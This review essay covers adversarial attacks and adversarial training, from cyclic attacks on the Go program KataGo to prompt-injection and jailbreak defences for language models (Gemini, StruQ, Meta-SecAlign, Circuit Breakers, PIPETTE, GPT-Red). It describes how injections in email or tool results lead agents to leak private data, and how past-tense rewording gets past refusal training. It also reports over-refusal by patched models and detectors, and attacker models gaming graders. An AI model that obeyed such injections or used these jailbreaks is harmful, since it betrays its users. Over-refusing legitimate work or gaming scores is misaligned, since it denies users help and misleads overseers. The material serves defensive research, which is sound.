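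Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. By December 2023 KataGo had received more than three times as much of this adversarial training, but another retrained cyclic attacker won 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Training each attacker, including the earlier attackers it was built from, took 13% as much computation as training KataGo. The December attacker made almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this was because adversarial training had left fewer shapes that worked.

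Another attack, the *gift attack*, doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but the attacker has arranged the game so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. As a result, a group that the attacker had seemed certain to lose survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The gift attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, after using 6% as much computation as KataGo.

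KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which made a larger, elongated ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training took 9% as much computation as KataGo's in total, but most of that had gone into earlier attackers. The new training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of what KataGo had used.

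### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had relied on a small share of hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough method, *iterated adversarial training*, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round they trained the program against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. They repeated this nine times.

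After each round, the defended program beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat all earlier attackers too. But the attacker from the ninth round, which the program had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This attacker had used 26% as much computation as the defended program.

All nine attackers used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and especially the shape of the group inside it. The second attacker put a very large group in the middle, for example, while the ninth used a small diamond. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can beat the others in almost the same way. The program learned to handle each variation without learning what the variations had in common.

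Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never faced the programs from the earlier rounds. One started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring. It found a cyclic attack anyway, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defended program's computation. They call it the *atari* attacker, after the Go term for a stone or group that the opponent can capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones in that state. At the end it threatens to cut the ring at a weak point. The program closes the gap instead of capturing one of the exposed stones, and the attacker takes the whole ring.

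At 4,096 visits, however, the atari attacker won only 4% of games. The other new attacker, which starts by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training. The program therefore became harder to beat with a fresh attack when it could search more. The ninth-round attacker's wins show that successful attacks still existed at high search budgets, but these two training runs didn't find them.

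The training also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version beat it in 66% of games. The final program was still superhuman, and in theory it could have learned to resist the attack without getting weaker.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail for large groups. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch, using only games it played against itself. With enough search, the program reached roughly the level of the best human players.

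The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, the attacker had used 4.7 times as much computation as the transformer program, and the additional training alone took 73% as much as the program.

The failure also occurred on a smaller 11 × 11 board, where the transformer gave White an average win rate of 79.9% at 512 visits in a position that Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered White's estimated win rate to 1.7%. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

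Training by self-play is now a more likely cause. When a program plays only itself, both sides have the same blind spot. If the program fails to detect that a ring is vulnerable, neither side is likely to attack it, so the mistake rarely leads to a loss in training.

### How search changes the results

The win rates in Tseng and colleagues' experiments depend heavily on how many visits the defended program uses. A dash in this table means they give no exact rate for that number of visits. The last column compares the total computation used to train each attacker with that used to train the defended program.

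| Defended program | Attacker | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
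| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The paper's introduction gives higher win rates without stating how many visits the program used. It says a retrained attacker won 92% of games against the program trained on hand-made positions, and the ninth-round attacker won 90%. The ninth-round attacker won 59% at 4,096 visits, but it had trained against a program using at most 512, so the 90% was probably measured at a similarly low number. The 92% is probably a low-visit figure too, because the attackers that beat the December 2023 and May 2024 versions won 65% and 75% at 4,096 visits.

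More search helps against the gift attack because the loss comes only a few moves after KataGo's mistake. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the attacker captures the ring, so even a long search may miss it. The defended programs also needed more additional search visits to beat the strongest cyclic attackers than they would have needed to beat a copy of themselves.

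### Cheap defences and costly attacks

In the experiment with nine rounds, training the defended program took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. On average, blocking an attack took 31 GPU-days and finding one took 568. A similar imbalance may apply to KataGo's own defence. KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of this went into games that started from cyclic positions, the defence took about 55 GPU-days. The final training alone of the attacker that beat the May 2024 version took 293 GPU-days.

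The relative compute figures in the table can therefore be misleading, because they compare the attacker's training with all of KataGo's training in Go, not with the compute needed to defend against one attack. But a defender who wants to block attacks before anyone uses them has to spend compute on both finding them and defending against them, while an attacker needs to find only one that works.

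Most of the attackers that beat adversarially trained programs took more compute in total than the original attacker, which used 2,223 GPU-days, and they won less often at 4,096 visits. The gift and atari attackers took less, at 1,865 and 1,401 GPU-days, but they worked well only when the defended program searched little. Later results don't show a steady rise in the compute needed to attack KataGo, though Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make the amount prohibitive. Retraining the attacker took 1,155 GPU-days for the May 2023 version but only 293 for the May 2024 version. The second attacker also won more often, but it had a better starting point because it built on the first.

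An early comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* said that KataGo might have one or two faulty concepts that adversarial training could repair, or so many weaknesses that an attacker could always find another. The later attacks offer some support for the first possibility, because almost all of them used a ring. But most of the attackers were trained from one that already used the cyclic attack, so they were likely to find another version of it. Tseng and colleagues started two attackers from the version that didn't yet use the ring. These became the atari attacker and the gift attacker, and one of the two found a different kind of weakness, though this is a very small sample.

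The results would be discouraging even if the ring were the only weakness. The programs saw many examples of it but didn't learn the general lesson that people learn from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which an ordinary skilled person could take over and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur can block these attacks almost every time.

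Both forms of adversarial training passed the removal test that repeats the old attack unchanged, but failed the one in which researchers train the attack again. They suppressed the cyclic attack, and some of the protection was substantial, but neither eliminated the vulnerability class.

### Proposed remedies and later results

Since each known attack is easy to block, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Nobody knows how large it would have to be. Nine rounds were not enough, and finding attacks was the slow part. They therefore suggest more efficient ways to find varied attacks, such as disturbing the network's internal state directly instead of searching for moves that would mislead it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different failures in multi-agent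 games without training an attacker. It is much faster than the attack on KataGo, but finding varied failures would not be enough, since a program would still have to learn something general from them.

Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of different opponents, some of which might discover the ring early. Other methods aim directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, and one has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. A developer could also keep updating the program while attackers learn to beat it. In all the experiments above, the attacker trained against a frozen program, which gave it as much time as it needed to find a weakness.

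Changing the network still has some promise. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on human games. They tested it in 30 games from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The original cyclic attacker won 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network. But they didn't retrain the attacker against the new network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had seemed even safer, losing 2.5% of games from a normal start to the original attacker, until they retrained the attacker against it.

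KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. In its notice *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse games, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attackers. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

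## Language models trained on collected attacks

KataGo's developers added positions from known attacks to its training games. Similarly, developers of language models often collect attacks that worked, pair each with the answer the model should have given, and retrain the model on the pairs.

### From attacks to training examples

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. In their threat model, the attacker plants instructions in an email or a calendar entry. When the user asks for a summary, the model reads the instructions and sends private data, such as the user's passport number, to the attacker. Google built its training set in three steps:

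1. The team generated many realistic conversations in which Gemini uses tools, such as one that fetches email, and can see invented private data.
2. It ran automated attacks on Gemini and put thousands of successful injections into these conversations.
3. It produced a safe answer to each injection. To get one, it added a warning to the prompt, which made Gemini resist many of the attacks, and kept the answers that did only what the user had asked.

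Google then fine-tuned Gemini to give the safe answers. It also used reinforcement learning, which needs no example answers because it rewards good answers that the model writes itself.

With images, a developer can limit the change in each pixel value to 8 on a 0–255 scale and know that the correct label stays the same. Text has no similar limit that guarantees the meaning is preserved. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while an attacker can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning. In prompt injection, the right response also depends on who wrote the text. "Forward this to Anna" is an instruction if the user types it, and may be an attack if it arrives in a stranger's email.

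Attacks are also harder to search for in text than in images. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but nothing lies halfway between two words, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known method that uses gradients this way, takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each to find one 20-token string, according to Nasr and colleagues. That is 256,000 queries for one attack, whereas Mądry and colleagues computed seven gradients per image. This much computation is a reason to collect attacks once and reuse them.

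### Early warnings

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to make failures extremely rare in a simple task. They trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Over three rounds, they collected examples of injuries that the classifier had missed and trained it on them. Contractors wrote the first examples, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then wrote more with a tool that suggested words likely to fool the classifier.

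Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another failure, from 13 minutes to 26 on average with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The remaining failures also tended to be milder, with injuries that the text only implied. But on ordinary stories the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after, so that test could not detect the improvement. Despite this miss rate of less than 0.1%, a motivated person with the tool could still find a failure within half an hour.

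Two years later, a simple change of wording defeated the safety training of several leading models. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. With up to 20 rewordings of each, it complied with 88% as judged by GPT-4, or 65% as judged by Llama-3 70B, which was stricter. Questions about the future worked less well.

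The change from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the newer GPT-4o resembles the history of software patches. By the stricter judge's count, ready-made GCG strings and past-tense questions each worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 47% of requests. On GPT-4o, the GCG strings worked for only 1% of requests, but past-tense questions worked for 65%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then patched GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. At 2% of the training data, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time. The patch generalised to new requests in the past tense, though the experiment doesn't show whether it helped against any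 other rewording.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, still complied with 84% and 78% of the requests phrased in the past tense, though often with less useful detail. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

### What three defences train

Researchers have proposed several ways to train models to resist attacks more generally. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is modelled on the parameterised query. An ordinary program puts the developer's instructions and the outside data into separate parts of the model's input. It marks the boundary with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of them from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary.

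The model then has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to any outside data, sometimes after a fake answer that made the first task look finished. In every example, the correct response followed only the developer's instruction. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model keeps rewriting an attack on another, succeeded 9% of the time against a Llama model and 36% against a Mistral model. GCG succeeded more than half the time against both.

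These results show that the analogy with SQL fails inside the model. A database never runs the text in a placeholder. StruQ's program guarantees the boundary between prompt and data, but training only gives the model a tendency to ignore instructions in the data.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, keep the separation but use DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer does the user's task, and the worse one follows the injection. They found that an earlier version of the method had taught Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to ignore whatever instruction came last, because the simulated injections always came at the end of the data. When an agent's last instruction was the user's own request, the model sometimes returned nothing.

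The researchers fixed this by placing about half of the injections at the start. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that handle things like email and files, the share of tasks the model completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%. The attack success rate also rose, from zero to 1.9%, so a developer who looked only at security would have preferred the model with the shortcut. The improved model was still vulnerable to a new search. On another benchmark, GCG succeeded against it 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% before the training.

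Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, trains the model's internal state instead of its answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, combine two losses:

$$L_{\text{harm}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{old}}(x),\,r_{\text{new}}(x))\big)\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\lVert r_{\text{old}}(x)-r_{\text{new}}(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $r_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the lists of numbers that represent a text $x$ inside the original model and the retrained one. The first loss pushes the new representation of harmful text until it is at right angles to the old one, so the model can't continue the harmful answer. The second loss keeps the representation of ordinary text where it was.

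The training set for Circuit Breakers relies on harmful answers rather than a list of attacks, although Nasr and colleagues group the method with defences trained on existing attacks. Zou and colleagues reason that a harmful answer has the same internal representation whichever attack produced it, so a developer only needs to cover the answers. They were trying to remove an internal cause of these answers. In their tests with attacks not used in training, Circuit Breakers lowered the average success rate against Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%.

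A month later, Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate by directly adjusting the numbers that represent the input. This attack requires the model's weights, and the adjusted numbers may not match any text a person could type, so the defence might still hold against ordinary users.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked these three defences and nine others in October 2025. All their attacks followed the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, select the most promising attempts, and use them to propose better ones. They ran the loop in four ways:

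- **Gradients.** They used GCG against one defence, but found such methods unreliable for text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model made five attempts per session, seeing the response and a score after each. It had 32 sessions for every test case, and training on the scores improved it as it went.
- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per case.
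- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | At least 95% against each |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 100%, every case tested, and 96% |
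| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, and 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, and the evolutionary search raised that to 96%. Circuit Breakers failed on every request from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and this time the attacker used only text. StruQ's failure was less surprising, because the original paper had already reported that GCG usually worked against it. Many of the successful attacks on StruQ posed as messages from the system. The attacker could not forge StruQ's boundary, but could write data that the model treated as an instruction.

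The detectors are mostly small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They missed injections that read like routine office procedures. They also blocked legitimate work. Adding the Protect AI detector to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Collectively, the human contestants beat every challenge they faced, including the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

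Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, as researchers had already found with images, and that training must include a continuing search for new attacks. The results for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign fit the first claim well. The second relies on the evidence from images, since none of the three trained defences used such a search. Circuit Breakers also failed, even though it didn't depend on a list of attacks, which suggests that reliance on a fixed set isn't the only problem.

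### How to read the success rates

The 96% rate is the share of test cases in which the search found at least one working injection, with up to 800 queries per case, not the share of all injections that worked. The 2% rate comes from a fixed attack, so part of the gap reflects the number of attempts rather than better attacks. Single attempts by people usually failed. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, 0.4% of contestants' submissions succeeded.

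Running the same search on models with and without the defence gives a fairer comparison. Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. Against the original Llama, the search succeeded in every case, with a median of 14 queries per success. Against Meta-SecAlign, it succeeded in 96% of cases, with a median of 37. The training raised the median number of queries to about 2.6 times the original, a small gain for a defence that had seemed to stop nearly everything. In addition, an attacker often needs far fewer queries than the full budget allows.

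A more serious limitation is that the researchers gave their attackers information that real attackers may not have, such as a detector's confidence score or the probability of the desired response. Contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees none of this. Such an attacker could practise on a private copy of the model, though, and anyone can download Meta-SecAlign's weights. Practising is harder when a company keeps its model and defences secret and limits how often each account can query them.

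The rates also can't be used to rank the defences. Success against StruQ meant making a model print a particular word, while success on AgentDojo meant making an agent carry out an unwanted action. The test cases, models and search methods differed as well.

More recent models vary widely even against fixed attacks. Chen and colleagues report in a later revision of the Meta-SecAlign paper that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, which tests simpler tasks without tools, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%, so resistance in one setting doesn't ensure resistance in another. Even without an added defence, the smaller GPT-5 Mini resisted the evolutionary search better than Meta-SecAlign did. No fixed attack worked on it, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries.

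### Google's retest of Gemini

Google ran both kinds of test on its own retrained model. The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing injections that it had developed against Gemini 2.0. They had worked 92% of the time on that model, and they worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5:

| Search method | Tool under attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
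|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without this second test. These rates are also more worrying than the same rates would be in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, where an attacker could write a different injection for each case. Each rate here is the share of test conversations in which a single injection worked, so an attacker could send the same text to many people.

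The retraining lowered the six rates by 47 percentage points on average. It worked best against Beam Search, which adds random-looking tokens, and less well against TAP and Actor Critic, which write ordinary sentences. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar. Some protection still carried over to the calendar, where Beam Search and Actor Critic became less effective, but TAP remained almost as effective as before.

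The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language. If so, the training may have helped more than the table shows. But Google used the same three search methods to create the training data and to test the result, so a new attack method might have succeeded more often.

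Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability from adversarial training, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient. A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

### Fast patching

If attackers will always find new attacks, a developer can try to shorten how long each one works. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak strategies, including requests in code and long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden subject. They started with one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of it, each asking for something different. They then trained a classifier on the imitations to block such requests before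 they reached the main model.

Attacks that used the same strategies became more than 240 times less successful. The researchers also tested variants that the training had not included. For instance, they trained on requests written in two simple ciphers and tested on Morse code. These variants became more than 15 times less successful, and the system refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained with the full set of imitations.

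Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, much like the filters on the web form. The rules worked well against the original strategies but much worse against the variants. A trained classifier can therefore generalise to variants that a list of forbidden patterns misses, which is an advantage over the narrowest software patches.

But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody searched for new attacks against the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may design strategies to exploit it. Nasr and colleagues broke detectors that were also classifiers trained on known attacks, although the developers did not update them during the test.

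Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing classifiers could block as few as 12% of jailbreaks of an unfamiliar kind. Its own classifier flags unusual inputs and learns from them, and it blocked all the tested attacks after a median of two updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that screens live conversations while other software looks for new jailbreaks and harmful subjects. Each confirmed discovery starts a round of updates. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses stored knowledge about attacks to recognise new ones, and detected 93.1% of harmful inputs across more than ten types of jailbreak. These figures show that developers can catch up with attacks quickly, but they do not measure how quickly an attacker could get ahead again.

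The value of patching quickly depends on how long attackers take to find a new jailbreak. Suppose an attacker takes seven days to find one, and the developer blocks it one day after it is first used. The attacker then has a working jailbreak for one day in eight. If better tools cut the search to one day, that share rises to one half, even though the developer responds as fast as before.

The developer also has to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak by examining the conversation afterwards. Responding afterwards works best when an attacker needs many conversations to do harm, because the developer can step in after the first few. It gives little protection when a single answer is enough to do harm, or when instructions injected through one email have already made the model send a user's passport number to a stranger.

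## Training against attackers that keep searching

Training on collected attacks protects a model mainly against attacks like those in the collection. A developer can instead train against an attacker that keeps searching for new ones. If the search finds a wide enough variety of attacks, the model might learn what they have in common, and the training would then remove the weakness rather than suppress it. However, the attacker can find thousands of new attacks that are all variations on kinds already found.

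### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compares two tools that find prompt injections automatically, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The attacking model writes several injections for the same task, and each scores 1 if the agent under attack obeys it and 0 if not. Training then makes the attacking model more likely to write injections like those that scored above the group's average.

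Two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, were each run against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working injections and succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and tested both copies against one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that the training had not included. The most successful of the three worked on 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

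He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model copies recordings of correct behaviour. Training on PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings. But there were only 40 test tasks, so 47.5% against 27.5% means 19 tasks against 11. The other three differences were one or two tasks each, and on Llama PISmith had found just 7% more injections than RL-Hammer. The experiment shows that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't show that finding more usually makes the defence worse.

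### Rewarding new strategies

The researchers attribute this to both tools repeating a few strategies. An attacking model that discovers one reliable trick can keep earning rewards by reusing it across tasks. Both tools are designed to prevent this, but they encourage variety in the text rather than in the strategy. For example, RL-Hammer can reward injections for being worded differently, but its attacking model learned to earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences. An agent that learns from these attacks is trained on thousands of versions of the same trick.

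PIPETTE rewards the attacking model for new strategies instead. Whenever an injection works, a language model writes a short explanation of how it misled the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One injection might claim that the user's task is already finished, while another might present the attacker's request as an item on the agent's to-do list. The program turns each explanation into a list of numbers and looks for 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all of them:

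$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

Each column of $X$ is an explanation, and each column of the *dictionary* $D$ is a basic strategy. $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the explanations. The second penalises mixing many strategies, so that most explanations use only a few.

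To judge a new injection $d$, the program picks the dictionary entries that match it best, and another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. The program rescales this rating to a score $\mathrm{ES}(D,d)$ between 0 and 1, and gives the attacking model an extra reward:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi\,\big(1-\mathrm{ES}(D,d)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A working injection earns no extra reward if the dictionary explains it completely, however original its wording, and earns an extra reward of 1 if the dictionary can't explain it at all. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary from old and new strategies, so the attacking model can't keep earning the extra reward by repeating one new trick for the rest of training or by returning to an old one.

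The same score offers a way to test the explanation. He and colleagues asked how well each tool's discoveries explained a separate set of injections, which imitate the formatting of a conversation. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. Its collection also gave the strongest defence:

| Tool | Working injections found | Practice tasks broken | Worst-case success after reinforcement learning | Worst-case success after copying correct behaviour |
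|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

Using varied strategies probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because PIPETTE also found the most injections and worked on twelve tasks at each training step, while the other tools worked on four. Nobody has compared the language model's ratings with human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

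### What remained under adaptive attack

An agent can resist every injection by giving up whenever it sees suspicious text, but then it doesn't complete the user's task. Even with PIPETTE's attacks, training Llama to copy correct behaviour reduced the number of ordinary tasks it completed from 39 to 29 out of 97. The researchers therefore developed a training method that teaches the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains instructions for it and whether each action it plans serves the user's request.

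Their method also scores every token the agent writes. During training the developer knows which text is the injection, so the program can calculate how likely the agent would have been to write a token $y_j$ if told to ignore the injection ($z^+$) or to obey it ($z^-$):

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^-,y_{<j})}$$

$H'$ is everything the agent has read, including the injection. Suppose a token that opens the user's calendar has probability 0.6 under the instruction to ignore the injection and 0.1 under the instruction to obey it. Its score is $\log 6\approx1.8$, so the training encourages it. A token that starts a payment to the attacker would probably have a negative score. With this method, Llama completed 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 63, compared with 60 before training.

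He and colleagues then ran two adaptive searches, TAP and an evolutionary search, against agents trained with all of PIPETTE. Each search had about 250 attempts per task. The earlier defences in the table are Meta-SecAlign for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen.

| Model | Search | No added defence | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Evolutionary | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
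| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 40.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Evolutionary | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 50.0% | – | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Evolutionary | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The most impressive result is for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The evolutionary search succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks before the training and 4 afterwards. The tasks were chosen from those on which fixed attacks had already fooled an undefended model, so the test was harder than a random sample would have been. But the training also made Qwen3.6-27B worse at its users' tasks. It completed 87.5% and 90% of them when the two searches attacked it, down from 97.5%.

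The Llama results are less informative because the searches rarely succeeded even with no defence. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters. When Nasr and colleagues broke a bigger version of Meta-SecAlign, they used the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed about three times as many attempts. Even zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

PIPETTE also trains its attacking model only against the original agent, never against the improved one. The paper acknowledges that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the defensive training. It suggests that a second attacking model, starting from the same point as the first, would probably succeed too rarely to learn anything. That would be a sign of real progress, but the Go programs also beat the attackers they had trained against, then lost once those attackers had trained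 further.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

OpenAI's GPT-Red keeps training as its opponents improve. The attacker and the defenders start as capable reasoning models, and OpenAI describes a round of training as follows:

1. The program picks a defender and a task, such as answering an email.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to a website.
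3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender and sees what happens. It can revise the draft and try again many times.
4. The attacker submits a final version, and the program checks that it is valid.
5. The defender reads the attack and carries on with its task.
6. The program scores both models and updates their weights.

The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so refusing everything earns no reward. For jailbreaks, the program instead scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower.

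The validity checks stop the attacker from cheating. A real attacker might control one web page but not the agent's search tool, so an attack that changes anything outside its assigned place earns no reward. The program can also reject attacks that are too long or in the wrong format. For jailbreaks, it rejects requests that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

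These checks don't catch everything. In one example from OpenAI's paper, a defender was told not to output certain symbols, and the attacker asked it to reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. OpenAI says its attackers often exploit such ambiguities, so some of their successes reveal faults in the scoring rather than in the defender.

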